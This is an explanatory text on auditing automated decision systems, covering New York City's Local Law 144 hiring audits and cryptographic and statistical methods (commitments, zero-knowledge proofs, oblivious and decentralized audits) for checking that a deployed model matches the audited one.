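Amsterdam audited its model voluntarily, but New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The required audit covers only part of one of the three layers. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the auditor measures only disparate impact by race and gender. An employer can comply without anyone describing the tool's logic or explaining individual rejections. The auditor normally works from historical data on the tool's use, which could show what happened to real candidates. But Cen and Alur note that the data may in some circumstances come from other employers, and that the rules leave auditors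 to decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect.

For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and 25 of each score above the median, but the ten highest scorers are all men. The ratio of the two groups' shares is 1.0, yet an employer that interviews only the top ten will interview no women. An auditor who knew the employer's real cut-off would find this disparity.

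Few audits are public. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every one they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, but the law does not apply to every company on that list, so this figure is not a compliance rate. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers have broad discretion to decide whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law, has decided that its tool is exempt or does not use one. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using such tools.

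Missing data is another obstacle. Many employers do not record applicants' race or gender, according to a Cornell University study summarized in PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list data reliability among the problems their auditing firm met in building software for these audits.

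New York City enforces its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. Complaints are unlikely to reveal a harm that people cannot see, and a rejected candidate does not know how the tool scored anyone else. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticized how the city handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, reports that the Comptroller's office found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, where the city had found one. The responsible department has agreed to most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,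 NYC Promises Improvements*.

In 2026, the Comptroller also reviewed how New York City governs the AI that its agencies use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on those agencies to declare their own tools. This creates a similar difficulty, because an auditor cannot test a system that nobody has declared.

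## Linking the audited model to the deployed one

An audit describes the model that the auditor queried. The lender's auditor queried one formula on one occasion, but the lender may use a different one for someone who applies six months later.

The most common reason for a difference is an update. If the lender retrains its model and the penalty for district K rises from 10 points to 20, the address changes the decision in two of the four pairs of applicants instead of one, and the audit report is out of date. The applicants can also change while the model stays the same, which specialists call drift. In the earlier case where K's residents missed fewer payments than other people, approval rates were equal, but a gap would open if their payment records worsened. Business rules are a third source of difference. The lender might refuse all large loans requested through the branch that serves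 K, and an auditor who queried only the model would miss that rule.

The lender may also treat the auditor differently from its customers. Research has shown that both explanations and audit answers can be manipulated to make a system look better than it is.

A system can also change during a study without anyone intending to mislead. From September to December 2020, researchers ran a randomized experiment on Facebook that compared its news feed algorithm with a feed in reverse chronological order. After the US election that November, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to the algorithm to limit false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced the misinformation seen by the control group, which used the algorithm. Readers of the published results could therefore have concluded that the normal algorithm curbs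 misinformation. Meta, Facebook's owner, told the journal *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the changes. According to Courthouse News, the study's independent rapporteur said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

### Version records and commitments

A dated record of every version in use lets researchers at least separate the data from before and after a change. The lender can make this record hard to falsify by adding a fingerprint of each version, a short string that a hash function calculates from the model's files. Changing a single digit in the files produces a different string.

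*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that makes such fingerprints a routine part of running models. Each fingerprint covers a bundle of files, including the model's weights and the settings needed to run it. Any change to the bundle, even a recalibration, invalidates all earlier proofs about it. The lender's bundle should also include the decision threshold and the business rules. Otherwise, the lender could lower the threshold from 40 to 30 and keep the same fingerprint.

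A plain fingerprint can reveal a simple model. The lender's formula consists of a few round numbers, so a competitor could calculate the fingerprint of every plausible formula until one matched. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by mixing in a random number that the lender keeps secret. The published commitment then reveals nothing about the model, but the lender cannot later claim that it stands for a different one. This takes little computation, and the main assumption is that nobody can break the underlying cryptography. However, the lender could publish a commitment to one model and make its decisions with another.

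### Proving which model made a decision

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The lender could use one to prove that a score of 40 came from the committed model, while keeping the formula secret. A false statement has a negligible chance of passing the check.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, extend this from decisions to explanations. A bank that keeps its model secret could calculate explanations from a different model or choose whatever settings give the most convenient result. Their system uses LIME, the method that fits a simple model around one case, and works as follows:

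1. The bank commits to its model's weights and to a secret random number. It also publishes or commits to the settings for LIME.
2. The customer submits an application together with another random number.
3. The two numbers together determine which variations of the application LIME will test, so neither side can choose them.
4. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.
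5. The customer's software checks the proof.

Such proofs are slow to produce, so the bank doesn't repeat the whole calculation inside the proof. For example, it solves LIME's regression outside the proof and proves only that the solution is close enough to the best one.

With standard LIME, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof and the customer about 0.12 seconds to check it. The proof was at most 13 kilobytes. A variant that first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision took 4.85 minutes to prove, compared with 1.17 minutes for the equivalent version of standard LIME. Yadav and colleagues ran these tests on a server with 64 processors but did not deliberately spread the work across them. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 applications would take 25 hours.

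The models were also very small. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, the random forests had five or six trees, and the datasets had 14 to 23 features. Rounding the neural networks' weights so that the proof software could handle them reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

A valid proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly, but LIME's explanation may still be misleading. Its ranking of features can depend on the weighting, as it did for one of the lender's applicants. Committing to a weighting stops the lender from choosing a new one for each applicant, but it could still choose a poor one for everybody. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that their system cannot rule out a model whose owner trained it to produce harmless explanations, which would require a separate proof about the training.

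A related system, *FairZK* (2025), proves that a secret model meets a chosen fairness score. Customers can then check that their own decisions came from the same committed model.

### The cost of checking every decision

Scaramuzza and colleagues compared the time taken by proofs and by other methods. The first three rows below are their own measurements for a logistic regression with 110 parameters. The last two are results they cite for larger image models on other hardware, so the times are not directly comparable.

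| Method | Cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No proof | 5 microseconds per decision | The company |
| Proof for 1% of decisions | 6 milliseconds per decision on average | The cryptography and the sampling |
| Proof for every decision | About 600 milliseconds per decision | The cryptography |
| Secure hardware | 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal running time | The chip's manufacturer |
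| Calculation split between two parties | About 30 seconds for one image | That the parties do not collude |

Proving each decision therefore takes about 100,000 times as long as making it, but 600 milliseconds is still acceptable for a loan application. Proving only a sample of decisions suits a service that handles thousands of requests a second, although it can miss rare substitutions. If the lender used a different model for 50 out of 10,000 decisions and could not predict which ones it would have to prove, a 1% sample would have only about a 39% chance of including at least one of the 50.

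These proofs apply to a rounded version of the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite rounding errors of up to one part in a thousand, which could raise a score from 39.98 to 40.02 and change an acceptance into a refusal. The auditor therefore needs to check cases close to the threshold. The proof systems Scaramuzza and colleagues tested would also be insecure against a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which matters if a regulator wants to rely on a proof decades later.

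A valid proof about a committed model does not show that the live service uses that model. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and suggest three ways to close it. Secure hardware can certify which program is running, signed logs can record each time the service loads a model, and a hash chain can link every input and output to the commitment. In a hash chain, each record contains the fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an old record breaks the chain. None of these would reveal a refusal that an employee made outside the system. To find one, the auditor would have to compare the log with the letters that applicants received.

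### Auditing an encrypted model

Sometimes the people running a model cannot inspect it. For example, several banks might use secure multi-party computation to train a credit model together without showing one another their customers' records. This method splits the data into meaningless pieces held by different computers, which calculate with the pieces and reveal only the result.

The same secrecy makes an audit difficult, because a bank could give the auditor different data from what it used in training. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a system called Arc. After training, Arc issues a short receipt that ties the model to its training data. When the model makes a decision, Arc adds the applicant's record and the result to the receipt. The applicant can later present the receipt and ask for an audit. The banks must then resupply their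 original data and model, still in pieces, and Arc checks them against the receipt before it calculates anything. The available audits include KernelSHAP and a test of whether similar applicants get the same decision.

The receipts add little to training time. For a logistic regression on income data, encrypted training took 119 seconds and the receipts added 5. Two earlier ways of checking the data would have added more than 500 seconds each. For a language model with 85 million parameters, Lycklama and colleagues estimated that the receipts would add 11 minutes to 5.4 days of training. These figures assume that the computers follow the instructions and share a fast local network. The receipt for a decision takes up 720 bytes. Checking one decision takes at least ten times as long as the encrypted decision itself, but this is still seconds or minutes.

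Arc assumes that at least one of the computers doing the calculation is honest, and some faster versions require an honest majority. It also reveals the result of the audit, so the banks have to decide which audits disclose too much.

Encryption also makes programming mistakes harder to notice. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes fairness measures calculated with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The software could only add these numbers, so the developers had to rewrite each measure, and a mistake in doing so could have corrupted the results unnoticed. They tested their most complicated measure on artificial data with known gaps between groups. An auditor should ask for a similar test before relying on a figure that nobody can recalculate by hand.

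### Hiding the real audit questions

Proofs and encrypted audits require a lot from the company. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose a lighter method that leaves the model unchanged but hides which answers the auditor will use. The procedure is as follows:

1. The auditor and the lender agree on a large set of applications.
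2. The lender records its model's decision on every application and commits to the full list.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and retrieves those decisions by private information retrieval, a technique that hides from the lender which entries the auditor reads.
4. The auditor calculates the gap in approval rates from the subset.
5. For some of the applications, the auditor compares the lender's decision with one obtained independently, for example through the lender's public website.

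The last step is the one that connects the audit to the deployed system. If m of the n recorded decisions are false and the auditor makes k comparisons, the chance of finding at least one false decision is

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where q is the chance that the lender fails to recognize an application as one the auditor will check. Suppose 20 out of 400 decisions are false and q is 0.8. Ten comparisons would then expose the lender about 34% of the time, and 30 comparisons about 71% of the time.

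Godinot and colleagues applied this formula to models trained on three datasets. They assumed that the company wanted to hide half of the gap between two groups, that q was 0.8 and that the auditor made 50 comparisons.

| Data and groups compared | True gap, percentage points | Chance of detection, questions known | Chance of detection, questions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 68% | 90% |
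| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 2.8 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit card default, education | 4.4 | 15% | 27% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 | 2% | 3% |

Hiding the questions often nearly doubles the chance of detection. But the number of comparisons matters at least as much. With only five, the chance of detection for race in the COMPAS data falls from 90% to 21%. The method is weakest when one group is small, as in the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases.

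The results also depend on how cautious the company is. A company that cannot see the questions has to allow for an unlucky sample, and the published figures are for one that hides its entire gap to be safe. A company willing to risk failing the audit would falsify a smaller share of its answers, so the advantage of hiding the questions would shrink.

Retrieval takes about a millisecond per question for a small list of answers and 3.6 seconds for an eight-gigabyte list. The lender has to run its model on the whole agreed set, but the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size. The method assumes that a regulator can require the lender to take part and that the set resembles the people the lender serves. Because both sides know the set, the lender could still falsify its answers across all of it, and the auditor would then depend on the comparisons.

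### What a finite audit can guarantee about later changes

Without commitments or proofs, an audit limits later changes only for the cases that the auditor examined. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. In their setting, the auditor sees a model's decisions on B people from a known population. The company may then deploy any model that gives the same decisions for those B people. However well the auditor chooses them, the gap in approval rates can grow by at least

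(N − B) / s

where s is the size of the larger group and N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if they changed. These are the refused members of the favoured group and the approved members of the other group. When the formula gives a negative number, the bound is zero.

Suppose the lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants from K and 750 of 1,000 from elsewhere. N is then 250 + 500 = 750. After an audit of 150 people, the gap could still grow by (750 − 150)/1,000, or 60 percentage points, from 25 to 85. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to examine all 750 people counted in N. The bound is exact when the groups are the same size, as they are here.

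An auditor also wants a sample that reflects the model's true gap, so cannot use every query on the people who matter most for later changes. With equal numbers from each area and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the possible increase in the example would rise from 60 to about 65 points. A sample that represents the current model more accurately can therefore offer less protection against a later one.

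This bound covers the worst case, in which the company can deploy a model that treats each person arbitrarily. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to logistic regression or a small neural network, the gap grew by less than the bound. In the COMPAS data, auditing more than about 50 people left very little room for a logistic regression to change. An auditor who knows that the lender will keep using a simple type of model can therefore conclude more from the same sample.

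If customers can check that every decision comes from the committed model, the lender cannot make the substitution that the formula describes. It could still update its model openly, but it would need a new commitment and a new audit.

### When a certificate covers only the audit data

A cryptographic certificate can be mathematically sound and still give false reassurance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) point out that many schemes prove a property only for the dataset used in the audit. In one of their experiments, a model certified as more than 99% accurate on the audit data was less than 30% accurate on new cases of the same kind. They reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

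In their remedy, the company commits to its model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample, so it cannot fit the model to that sample. The company then proves how the committed model performs on the sample.

The sample has to be large. Suppose the auditor wants at most 10% of a model's decisions to be wrong. With 10,000 fresh cases, the auditor could accept any model that got up to 12% of them wrong. The chance of accepting a model with a true error rate above 14%, or of rejecting one that met the 10% target, would be below one in a thousand. Halving these two-point margins takes 40,000 cases. Larger samples also require more computation for the proof.

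The auditor cannot safely reuse the sample once the company has seen much of it, so a public benchmark is unsuitable. This is a serious obstacle in credit, where the outcome of a new case is known only after somebody has repaid the loan or failed to repay it. Luck and colleagues also found that their remedy does not transfer easily to certificates about privacy in training, because the company has to choose the training data itself.

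### Monitoring after the audit

Even a certificate based on fresh data applies only while new applicants resemble those in the sample, so the lender needs to repeat some checks for as long as it uses the model. It can rerun the flip test whenever the model, threshold or business rules change, since that test needs only a few queries. It needs to monitor approval rates continuously because they can change even if the system stays the same.

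Monitoring small groups is slow. If the lender receives 5,000 applications a month and 1% come from K, it takes four months to collect 200 from the district. The earlier example needed about that many to show that a ratio of 0.67 was below 0.8. Error rates take longer to measure, because the lender has to wait to see who repays. An auditor can shorten the delay by submitting constructed applications, provided the lender treats them like real ones.

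Several organizations can also share the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for auditing language models that make yes-or-no decisions. Each auditor, such as a hospital or an employer, regularly submits a few of its own cases. It shares only four counts with the others: how many cases came from each of two groups, and how many in each group received a positive decision.

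The auditors add up these counts instead of averaging their separate estimates because each auditor sees an unusual part of the population. In one test with 20 auditors, the middle 90% of the separate estimates spanned 0.14 when the auditors had similar cases and 1.81 when their cases differed greatly. The total counts gave the correct gap for all the cases combined.

An auditor working for the company could report false counts, so the system gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. In tests on two datasets, no model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit were harder to judge. Biswas and colleagues assume that dishonest auditors do not coordinate, that the honest auditors' cases together represent the people the model serves, and that the company cannot distinguish audit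 cases from ordinary ones. The consistency check works best if the model stays the same, because an update could change an honest auditor's counts too. The auditors should therefore start a new series of reports for each version.

None of these safeguards can prove that anyone chose the right test cases or the right rule. Suppose the lender commits to its formula, proves that every decision comes from it and runs a flip test on it each month. If the test cases never include someone with a missed payment and low debt, every proof will be valid and every test will pass, even though the lender keeps refusing those people because they live in K.
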